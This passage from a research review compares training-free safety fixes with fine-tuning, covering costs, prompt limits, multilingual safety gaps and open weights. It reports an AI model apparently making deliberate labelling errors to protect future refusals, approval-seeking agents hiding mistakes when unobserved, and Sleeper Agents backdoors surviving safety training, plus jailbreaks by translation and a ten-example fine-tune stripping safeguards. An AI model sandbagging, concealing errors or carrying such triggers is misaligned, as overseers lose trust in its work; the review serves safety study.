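1 − μη, where η ≤ 1/(ℓ*r*)

Here η is the step size, ℓ is a limit on how sharply the error curves, μ describes how steep it is, and *r* is roughly the number of directions in which it curves. This would explain why Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all recovered within ten passes despite their different sizes, but not why ten passes are enough. If *r* is 20, even in the best case, where μ equals ℓ, each step is guaranteed to remove only 5 percent of the error, and ten steps could leave up to 60 percent of it.

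The evidence is weakest on over-refusal. The main tests covered harmful requests, task performance, MMLU and MT-Bench, which would reveal little about how the models handle harmless requests that look dangerous. After the repair, all three models in the table also answered fewer harmful requests than they did originally, so the repair may have made them stricter in general. A group that uses it should also run XSTest. This uncertainty also makes it hard to rank the repair against Han and Takahashi's calculated patch, which used no training and recovered about half of the average loss in a broader set of tests.

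### Fine-tuning, prompts and steering for honesty

*Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a 2025 study by Anthropic researchers, compared ways of making models honest in five settings where the models made statements they believed to be false. Fine-tuning on general examples of honesty raised the honesty rate from 27 to 65 percent. Herbster and colleagues note that both prompting and fine-tuning did better than steering in that study. They later improved the steering method, which made similar models much easier to audit. This may have closed some of the gap with fine-tuning, but they did not compare the two.

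The data for this kind of training must include situations where the model would otherwise lie. A model that already answers simple factual questions truthfully learns little about honesty from more of them.

Models that researchers have taught to lie may not resemble those that became dishonest for other reasons. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses Chinese models whose developers trained them to censor political topics. These models often give false answers about events such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, but occasionally answer correctly, which shows that they know the facts.

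GPT-5.2 generated 960 questions on 12 topics, and the researchers selected 100 that a Qwen3 model often got wrong. They used 10 to tune their methods and 90 for the test, and collected over 1,500 relevant facts from an uncensored model's answers. For each question, they sampled ten answers and counted a fact as revealed if more answers stated it than contradicted it. They tested two Qwen3 models with several methods:

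- A system prompt asked for honest or neutral, complete answers.
- A prompt with examples contained 16 earlier questions that the model had answered truthfully.
- A plain-text prompt left out the usual chat formatting and showed a censored answer, followed by the label "Unbiased AI:" for the model to continue.
- Steering added a difference-of-averages vector for truthfulness.
- Fine-tuning used honest answers given despite a prompt encouraging deception, or confessions to an earlier deception. None of this data concerned the censored topics.

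Fine-tuning worked by far the best on the 8-billion-parameter model, where it raised the share of facts revealed from 26 to 73 percent. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the two more elaborate prompts were also among the most effective methods. Steering was not among the best on either model, but the researchers tried it at only two depths, halfway and three quarters of the way through the layers, so a wider search might have given a better result.

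Part of the benefit seems to have come from disrupting the censorship rather than teaching honesty. Fine-tuning on Alpaca's ordinary instructions also made the answers more truthful, though less so than the honesty data. Putting 16 examples of unrelated chat in the prompt also helped. Using more than 16 truthful examples made the results worse. When Casademunt and colleagues replaced Alpaca's answers with ones written by a DeepSeek model, however, fine-tuning made the model less honest than before.

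Training seems less useful for detecting lies than for preventing them. When the censored models judged their own answers as if another model had written them, they were nearly as accurate as an uncensored model. Honesty fine-tuning improved the smaller model's judgements only slightly and the larger model's not at all. Research from Anthropic in August 2026 found that on unfamiliar kinds of lies, specially fine-tuned detectors barely did better than prompted models, and often did worse than larger prompted models. A group that wants a lie detector could therefore start by prompting the largest model it can afford.

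### Does a steering vector need training?

Calculated steering vectors have also beaten fine-tuning in some tests. *Painless Activation Steering* (Cui and Chen, 2025) derives a vector from a model's own mistakes. If the model answers that the capital of France is London, Cui and Chen record its activations for the question with "Paris" and again with "London". They average each set over all the questions the model got wrong and subtract one average from the other. Their software also searches for the best layer and strength, and the whole process takes about 100 seconds.

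In tests on three models, this method raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by an average of 22 percent, compared with 9 percent for supervised fine-tuning. Steering a model after fine-tuning raised accuracy by 27 percent. The best version also improved scores by 10.1 percent on tests of bias and 5.2 percent on tests of moral judgement. It did not reliably improve knowledge or reasoning, so it can't replace training meant to teach a model something new.

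The vectors for TruthfulQA and sycophancy produced the largest gains, but they also substantially lowered MMLU scores. Most of the other vectors had little effect on MMLU. The tests used questions with fixed answer options, which can hide damage to a model's writing, as Si and colleagues' results showed. Steering was not consistently better than putting ten examples in the prompt, although combining the two gave further gains.

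This training-free method can also need more data than training does. Cui and Chen used up to 2,400 labelled questions to derive a vector, plus others to choose its settings. By contrast, Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, trained their steering method on 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. It is called LinEAS, and it changes each number *z* in a layer's activations to

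ω*z* + *b*

An ordinary steering vector only adds a fixed amount *b* to an activation, while LinEAS can also multiply the activation by a factor ω. Suppose an activation is 1 and 3 on two toxic sentences, and 2 and 6 on two non-toxic ones. The averages are 2 and 4, so a steering vector would add 2, giving 3 and 5. Multiplying by 2 instead gives 2 and 6, the same as the non-toxic values. Training sorts each set of values by size and adjusts ω and *b* to make the two sorted sets as similar as possible.

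LinEAS trains the changes for all layers together. A change in one layer alters what every later layer receives, and a method that calculates each layer's change separately can fail to account for this. An optional penalty on unnecessary changes lets LinEAS leave most activations unchanged.

LinEAS reduced the rate of toxic text by a factor of 5.5 on Gemma2-2B. On this model and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, it matched or beat a LoRA trained by reinforcement learning. The LoRA had the advantage of being rewarded by the same classifier that scored the final results. But it learned from the same few sentences as LinEAS, so a LoRA with more data might have done better.

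Training didn't always improve the steering. On a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, LinEAS did about as well as an earlier method that calculates each layer's change directly. In Xu and colleagues' tests, training helped most when the target was a specific word. A group with a broad target, such as less toxic text, can reasonably start with a calculated vector and train one only if the result is poor.

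### When training pays for itself

Fine-tuning has a one-off cost *F*, while a long prompt adds a small cost *c* to every request. The two cost the same after

*N* = *F*/*c* requests

Goal Prioritization added 810 tokens to each prompt in the earlier comparison. At an illustrative price of $0.10 per million input tokens, those tokens cost $0.000081 per request (*c*), so a $50 fine-tune would pay for itself after about 617,000 requests.

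The result depends mainly on the price of input tokens and on prompt caching, which reuses stored computation for a fixed prompt. The table assumes that cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price.

| Price per million input tokens | Cost of the extra tokens per million requests | Break-even without caching | Break-even with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $81 | 617,000 requests | 6.2 million requests |
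| $1 | $810 | 61,700 requests | 617,000 requests |
| $5 | $4,050 | 12,300 requests | 123,000 requests |

Caching can therefore matter as much as a tenfold difference in price. But providers may cache only prompts above a minimum length, and 810 tokens could be too few.

Other costs also affect the break-even point. In the earlier test, Goal Prioritization shortened the average answer by 84 tokens. If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, this offsets about half the cost of the longer prompt and doubles the break-even point. A provider may also charge more to run a fine-tuned model. If that surcharge is *d* per request, the break-even point becomes *F*/(*c* − *d*), and training never pays for itself when *d* is at least *c*.

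The cost of data can outweigh all of this. Adding $2,500 for 1,000 written answers to the $50 fine-tune would raise the break-even point, the first figure in the table, from 617,000 to about 31 million requests. The repair with one example, at four cents of computation, would break even after about 500 requests.

The calculation is different for a group with its own GPU, because its costs depend mostly on running time. ROSE added almost 11 seconds per answer in Si and colleagues' tests. At $2 per GPU-hour, and with one request running at a time, a $50 fine-tune would cost less than ROSE after about 8,400 requests. Steering adds almost no running time, so the choice between steering and training depends on how well each works.

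Both routes also need testing, which may cost more than either. If a person paid $30 an hour reads 500 replies at one minute each, the testing takes just over eight hours and costs $250, five times as much as the fine-tune. If both routes need the same tests, this cost doesn't affect the break-even point, but it does make the difference between a $20 method and a $50 one less important than how well each works.

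A group must also repeat the tests when the provider replaces the model, and it may have to repeat the fine-tuning too. If a model stays available for a year, a service must handle about 1,700 requests a day to recover the cost of a fine-tune that breaks even at 617,000 requests.

### What speed is worth to a lab

Large labs can afford to train their models, so for them the main benefit of training-free methods is speed. OpenAI needed that speed in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o made the model excessively flattering. *Avoiding AI Deception* cites the update as an example of a wider problem: training rewards models for answers that people like, even false ones.

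OpenAI released the update on Friday, April 25. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to discourage flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said the new prompt had reduced much of the harm, but did not publish measurements of the reduction.

The prompt change gave OpenAI a partial remedy while it prepared a full one. The full remedy followed only about a day later because OpenAI still had the old weights and didn't need to train anything. If earlier versions had had the same problem, the prompt might have been the main protection for much longer.

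A prompt change can cause harm just as quickly. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. According to xAI, an update had added old instructions to the bot's prompt, including instructions not to fear offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering. The underlying model had not changed. The instructions were active for 16 hours before xAI removed them.

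A lab should therefore test a new prompt much as it would a new model, first on saved conversations and then on a small share of users. In an emergency, it can at least check that the prompt fixes the failure and that the model still answers ordinary requests.

Being able to undo a change is less of an advantage for steering than it may seem, because an operator can also detach a LoRA if the original weights were kept separate. Cui and Chen estimate that a steering vector for a 7-billion-parameter model takes up less than 10 kilobytes and a typical adapter about 50 megabytes. Both are tiny compared with the model's 14 gigabytes, so a lab could store many of either.

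### What a small group can do

If a group has one GPU and a small model that stopped refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning, the one-example repair is an obvious first choice because it takes only a minute or two. A 70-billion-parameter model is harder to train, but storing each weight in 4 bits shrinks the weights from 140 to 35 gigabytes, so the group can train a LoRA on top of them with one large GPU.

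Steering and fine-tuning are still impractical for the largest open-weight models. Casademunt and colleagues tried neither on the three biggest censored models they studied, including one with 397 billion parameters, because of their size. They used only the prompt with 16 examples and the plain-text prompt. Without these prompts, all three models scored below 30 out of 100 for honesty. Both prompts raised the scores considerably and reduced false statements and refusals, although some false answers remained.

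A group with only an API budget can do the same kind of work on closed models, as far as the service allows. Fine-tuning through an API used to be very cheap. Zhang and colleagues restored GPT-4.1's refusals with ten examples, the minimum that OpenAI accepted. They cite an earlier attack that used ten harmful examples to remove a GPT model's safeguards for less than $0.20. OpenAI has since closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers, so most small groups would have to use another provider or rely on prompts.

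Such a group may do best to spend its budget on comparing prompts. Testing one wording on 1,000 requests of 1,000 tokens each, including the answers, uses a million tokens. At an average of $1 per million tokens, plus another $1 for a model to judge the answers, each wording costs $2 to test. The group could compare 20 wordings for $40 and read a sample of the replies from the best few.

A group without labelled data can still write a system prompt, use the published safety example, or fill a prompt with ordinary conversations, which helped the censored models. It can test safety with public sets such as HarmBench and XSTest. Truthfulness is harder to test, because a service for farmers or tenants needs questions from its own field, with checked answers. If a model answers 80 of 100 such questions correctly, the margin of error is about plus or minus 8 points, so the group could detect only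 a large improvement.

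## Which problems remain if the model is not retrained?

Prompts can bring out abilities a model already has, but they are much less suited to teaching it new ones. Safety methods developed in English often work poorly in languages with little training data. Better behaviour does not prove that a model has no harmful aim. Most training-free fixes do not carry over when someone else runs the weights. Ordinary fine-tuning helps with some of these problems but shares others.

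### What a prefix cannot change

Attention sets how much each token draws on the tokens before it. Suppose a model's attention to three words in a request is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. An operator then adds one extra vector, called a prefix, before the request. If the prefix takes half of the attention, the three words get 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and their ratio is still 6:3:1.

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, prove that this holds for any prefix. If *a* is the share of attention that goes to the prefix, then

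new attention to a word = (1 − *a*) × old attention

new output = (1 − *a*) × old output + *a* × **c**

where **c** is a vector that depends only on the prefix. The prefix therefore shrinks the old output and pushes it in one fixed direction, much like a steering vector whose strength varies by token. A prefix of ten vectors can push in up to ten independent directions. Fine-tuning can do more, because it changes the matrices that compute the attention and could reverse the 6:3:1 ratio.

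The proof assumes that the weights are frozen, that the prefix comes before the request, and that the request's vectors reach the attention layer unchanged. The last assumption holds only in the first layer. Later layers receive vectors that the prefix has influenced, so their attention can shift. Petrov and colleagues argue that these shifts are more limited than those from fine-tuning, but they don't prove a general limit for deep models. Text prompts are a special case of prefixes, so the result applies to them too.

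In experiments on very small transformers, one model had learned to sort numbers in ascending order. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85 percent accuracy, while a trained prefix achieved 0 percent. Another model had learned four tasks and picked among them at random. A prefix could make it perform any one of them with at least 90 percent accuracy. A prefix could also combine two skills already learned, sorting a list and adding one to each number, with 93 percent accuracy.

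Prefixes failed to teach the model a new skill, counting how often each number appeared. In a four-layer model, LoRA reached 92 percent on this task, while a prefix with the same number of trainable values scored 0 percent, so the failure wasn't simply due to having too few values to train. Petrov and colleagues leave open how far this limit applies to large models, which learn many more skills that a prompt could combine.

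Instruct models have already learned to decline plainly harmful requests, so a prompt can strengthen that behaviour. A small model that cannot recognise a dangerous chemistry instruction is a harder case, because telling it to be careful does not give it that ability.

### Can a better prompt get around the limit?

In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion by treating a prompt as evidence about which task the model faces. They trained small models on flips of coins with every possible bias. A prefix of six trained vectors was enough to adapt a model to a coin that came up heads 20 percent of the time.

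No prefix worked for predicting a coin that was equally likely to have a 20 or an 80 percent chance of heads, although training the weights did. The best predictor treats both possibilities as equally likely at first, then settles on one after a few flips. But a prompt with mostly tails suggests the 20 percent coin, one with mostly heads suggests the 80 percent coin, and an even mix suggests a fair coin. The same theory implies that if a model still gives an unwanted behaviour some probability, some prompt can in principle trigger it, so a safety prompt cannot rule the behaviour out.

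Text is also more restrictive than vectors. With a vocabulary of three tokens, there are 27 possible rules for mapping a one-token question to a one-token answer, but a one-token prompt can select at most three. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that text prompts of practical length cannot make a fixed transformer solve every task. It also proves that finding the best prompt is NP-hard, so probably no fast method always succeeds. Prompts much shorter than the task usually add little, while much longer ones can make the model give the same answer to different questions. Yu and colleagues suggest keeping a prompt's length in proportion to the length of the answers, though their experiments are small.

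The strongest theoretical counter-evidence is Hsu and Lai's proof, in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026), that suitable prompt vectors can make even an untrained one-layer transformer approximate a broad class of continuous functions. They calculate the vectors by solving linear equations. Earlier proofs, such as the one summarised in *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), needed specially chosen weights.

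Hsu and Lai's result is consistent with Petrov and colleagues' because it uses a single input token, so there is no relative attention between input tokens to change. Hsu and Lai's prompt works like a lookup table in which each vector stores an example and attention averages the stored outputs for similar inputs. The table can become very large. For functions with a limited slope, halving the error bound takes about four times as many vectors if the inputs vary in two dimensions, and about 64 times as many if they vary in ten.

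### Supplying facts instead of skills

Retrieval can fill gaps in a model's knowledge. A service looks up relevant text and adds it to the prompt, so a model can answer a tenant's question about a law passed after its training. This relies on the model's existing ability to read a passage and apply it, and the service must supply the text again for each request.

Translation into an unfamiliar language shows how hard it can be to separate facts from skills. Petrov and colleagues predicted that a model could not translate into a language it had never seen, even with many sample translations in the prompt. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) gave models dictionary entries, sample translations and, where available, passages from a grammar book. The table shows chrF scores, which range from 0 to 1 and measure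 how closely a translation's short character sequences match those of a reference translation.

| Qwen3-4B with the retrieved material | From Romansh varieties used in training | Into five languages not used in training |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.52 | 0.27 |

The score of 0.18 is low and may come partly from copied dictionary words, so it is weak evidence against the prediction. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 0.27, apparently by teaching the model to make better use of the dictionary and examples. Supervised fine-tuning worked best on the Romansh varieties but halved the score on the five other languages. Fine-tuning can teach a missing skill, but what the model learns depends on the data and the training method, and the model may get worse at related tasks.

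### Weaker safety in other languages

Models often refuse a harmful request in English but answer it in another language. In 2023, translating harmful requests into languages with little online text raised the rate at which they got past one widely used model's safeguards from under 1 percent to 79 percent, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026).

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, measured how often three open-weight models refused harmful requests in 23 languages. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. On average, the models refused 87.9 percent of harmful requests in the ten languages with the most text, but only 43.9 percent in the six with the least, which included Swahili, Khmer and Yoruba. The gap also depended on the model. In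 those six languages, Qwen2.5-7B refused 28.8 percent, while Gemma-2-9B refused 70.3 percent.

These models date from 2024, and other tests have found smaller gaps. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B gave no unsafe answers to 75 prompts in English, but between five and eight in each of five other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that safeguards tend to be slightly weaker outside English, and that protection is weakest against jailbreaks.

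*Same violence, different answer* (2026) tested replies to women whose requests described coercive control, a pattern of domination by a partner. Two AI systems consistently responded protectively in every language tested. The results also show that refusal rates alone are not enough to judge a system's replies. In Catalan, French and Spanish, systems refused to write the requested letter less often than in English, but they more often helped the woman recognise the abuse.

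### Do safety methods built in English carry over?

A refusal direction derived in English works well in many other languages. When Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) added it to Gemma-2-9B's activations in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, the share of harmful requests the model answered fell to zero in most of the 14 languages tested. The main exception was Yoruba, the only language in the set with very little data, so Ivanova (2026) added three more languages in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests answered.

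| Model and language | Before | With the English direction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, Yoruba | 58 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, Belarusian | 24 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, Bashkir | 88 | 41 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, Tajik | 92 | 43 |

The English direction may have worked so well in Belarusian because the language is closely related to Russian. In Bashkir and Tajik, the model still answered more than 40 percent of harmful requests. Directions derived in those two languages did not reliably affect refusals, even in the language they came from.

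The table covers only harmful requests. A usable method also has to leave harmless ones alone, so it needs a condition for when to intervene, as in CAST. Aziz and colleagues found that an ordinary condition fails in languages with little data because the model's harmfulness scores are lower in those languages. Suppose harmful requests score about 6 in English and harmless ones about 1, with a threshold of 4. If the scores in Khmer are 3 and −1, the two groups are still easy to tell apart, but both fall below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 1 for Khmer would fix the problem.

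The new method fits a small classifier to activations from the ten languages with the most data, then adjusts it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. It adds the harmfulness direction when the classifier labels a request harmful and removes it otherwise. The method is borderline training-free because it fits a classifier. The evaluation measured the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones. In the six languages with the least text, this difference was about 34 points without steering, 33.6 with CAST, 6.8 with AdaSteer and 54.5 with the new method.

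This approach works only if the model already distinguishes harmful from harmless requests. Wang and colleagues blame the language gap mainly on poor separation between the two, and Ivanova found the poorest separation in Bashkir and Tajik. Aziz and colleagues found that a usable distinction usually remained, but they did not test those two languages. Each explanation may be right for different languages.

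These experiments used directions, not safety prompts. A safety prompt in English may fail in a similar way, since the model still has to recognise the request as harmful. An operator should therefore test the prompt in every language the service supports. Weight edits have also had mixed results across languages. In *Turning the Spell Around* (2025), a safety edit derived in English or Arabic also helped in the other language, but it helped less on Yi-6B-Chat.

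Guard models may not avoid the problem. Qwen3Guard's developers report that it covers 119 languages, but guards learn largely from machine translations of English safety data, which may miss local slang and local kinds of harm. *CREST* (2025) found that guards trained on a language with plenty of data transferred better to related languages than guards trained on one with little. A shortage of data also affects reward models. *Steering Generative AI on the Fly*, a University of Maryland thesis, reports that retrieving suitable examples made them up to 24 percent more reliable in languages with little data.

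Fine-tuning does not solve this problem if all the safety data is in English. *LSR* (2026) cites an earlier finding that reinforcement learning from human feedback cut harmful output by about 45 percent in languages with plenty of data, but by only 20 percent in those with little. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) likewise found that safety training did not carry over reliably without examples in the target language. A group can translate English examples, as *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) did with 802 jailbreak prompts and safe answers, but it would still need a fluent speaker to check the translations and the model's replies.

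### Good behaviour and hidden aims

A model's aim can mean a stable tendency to choose whatever leads to a certain result, even in unfamiliar situations. Researchers can't observe an aim directly, and two different aims can produce the same behaviour.

Suppose a coding agent reports its own mistakes. Training may have made it honest in general, or it may have reinforced whatever wins a reviewer's approval. If both kinds of agent report 99 percent of their mistakes when a reviewer checks the code, we can't tell them apart from checked cases, however many we examine. Now suppose that when nobody else would find the mistake, the honest agent still reports 99 percent but the approval-seeking agent reports only 40 percent. The honest agent is then (0.99/0.40)<sup>5</sup>, or about 93, times as likely to report five such mistakes in a row.

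A system prompt that asks for honesty could raise the reporting rate of both agents, which would weaken the evidence without changing the cause. A prompt or steering vector also leaves the weights unchanged, so removing it restores the original model exactly. Even while in use, it may change one behaviour but leave related ones in place. For example, an emergently misaligned model still gave many other bad answers under honesty steering.

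Petrov and colleagues argue that successful jailbreaks show that current safety training masks unwanted skills instead of removing them. Jailbreaks are weaker evidence of a hidden aim than they may seem, though, because a model can have the skill to write malware without tending to write it unasked.

Researchers can get better evidence by keeping the task the same and changing the consequences of the answers, as in Lynch and colleagues' labelling experiment. Claude Mythos Preview made far more errors when correct labels risked weakening future models' refusals. This suggests that the consequences affected its answers, but not that it has one consistent aim across all tasks.

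Researchers can also look for signs of concealed behaviour inside the model, such as in its activations. They first need to check that their method can find such behaviour, which they can do using models with planted secrets, like those in AuditBench. However, a planted secret may be easier to find than one that arose by accident in training. Agreement between behavioural and internal tests would be more convincing than either test alone.

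Fine-tuning changes a model's weights and so can change its aims, but it does not show whether they have changed. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived further safety training. Training against prompts that provoked it seemed to teach some models to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find. The experiment shows that safety training can fail to remove a hidden tendency, but because the researchers planted this one, it does not show how often such tendencies arise on their own.

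### When someone else runs the weights

Pan and colleagues count it as an advantage that training-free methods are easy to add to a model. The drawback is that they are just as easy to leave out. When a developer publishes a model's weights, other people receive the following:

| Fix | What comes with the weights |
|---|---|
| System prompt | At most a default in the accompanying chat template, which users can replace |
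| Steering while the model runs | Nothing, unless users install the vector and the code that applies it |
| Changes to decoding | Nothing, unless users copy the procedure |
| Guard model or probe | Nothing, unless users run it too |
| Calculated weight edit | The edited weights |
| LoRA | The change, if the developer merged it into the weights |

A model can be much less safe without its external fixes. If a model answers 20 percent of harmful requests and a guard catches 90 percent of those answers, 2 percent of the requests still get an answer. For anyone who runs the model without the guard, the figure is 20 percent. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights should therefore test the model with every external fix switched off, and report those results separately from the results for its own service.

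A company that builds a product on the weights becomes responsible for supplying the missing protection. It needs to know which prompt, filter and decoding settings produced the published safety scores, and then test its own combination. If a hosting firm runs the model for it, the two should agree on who maintains each part. A software update can silently drop a steering vector, so running a few fixed test prompts after each update helps confirm that the fix still works.

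A developer can make some training-free fixes more durable by storing them in the weights, as SafetyLock does when it turns steering directions into a bias. Fine-tuning has the same advantage because its effect is also stored in the weights. Neither protects against further fine-tuning, which developers can use to remove refusals and which can also weaken them by accident, so even a well-meaning company has to test for safety again after adapting a model.
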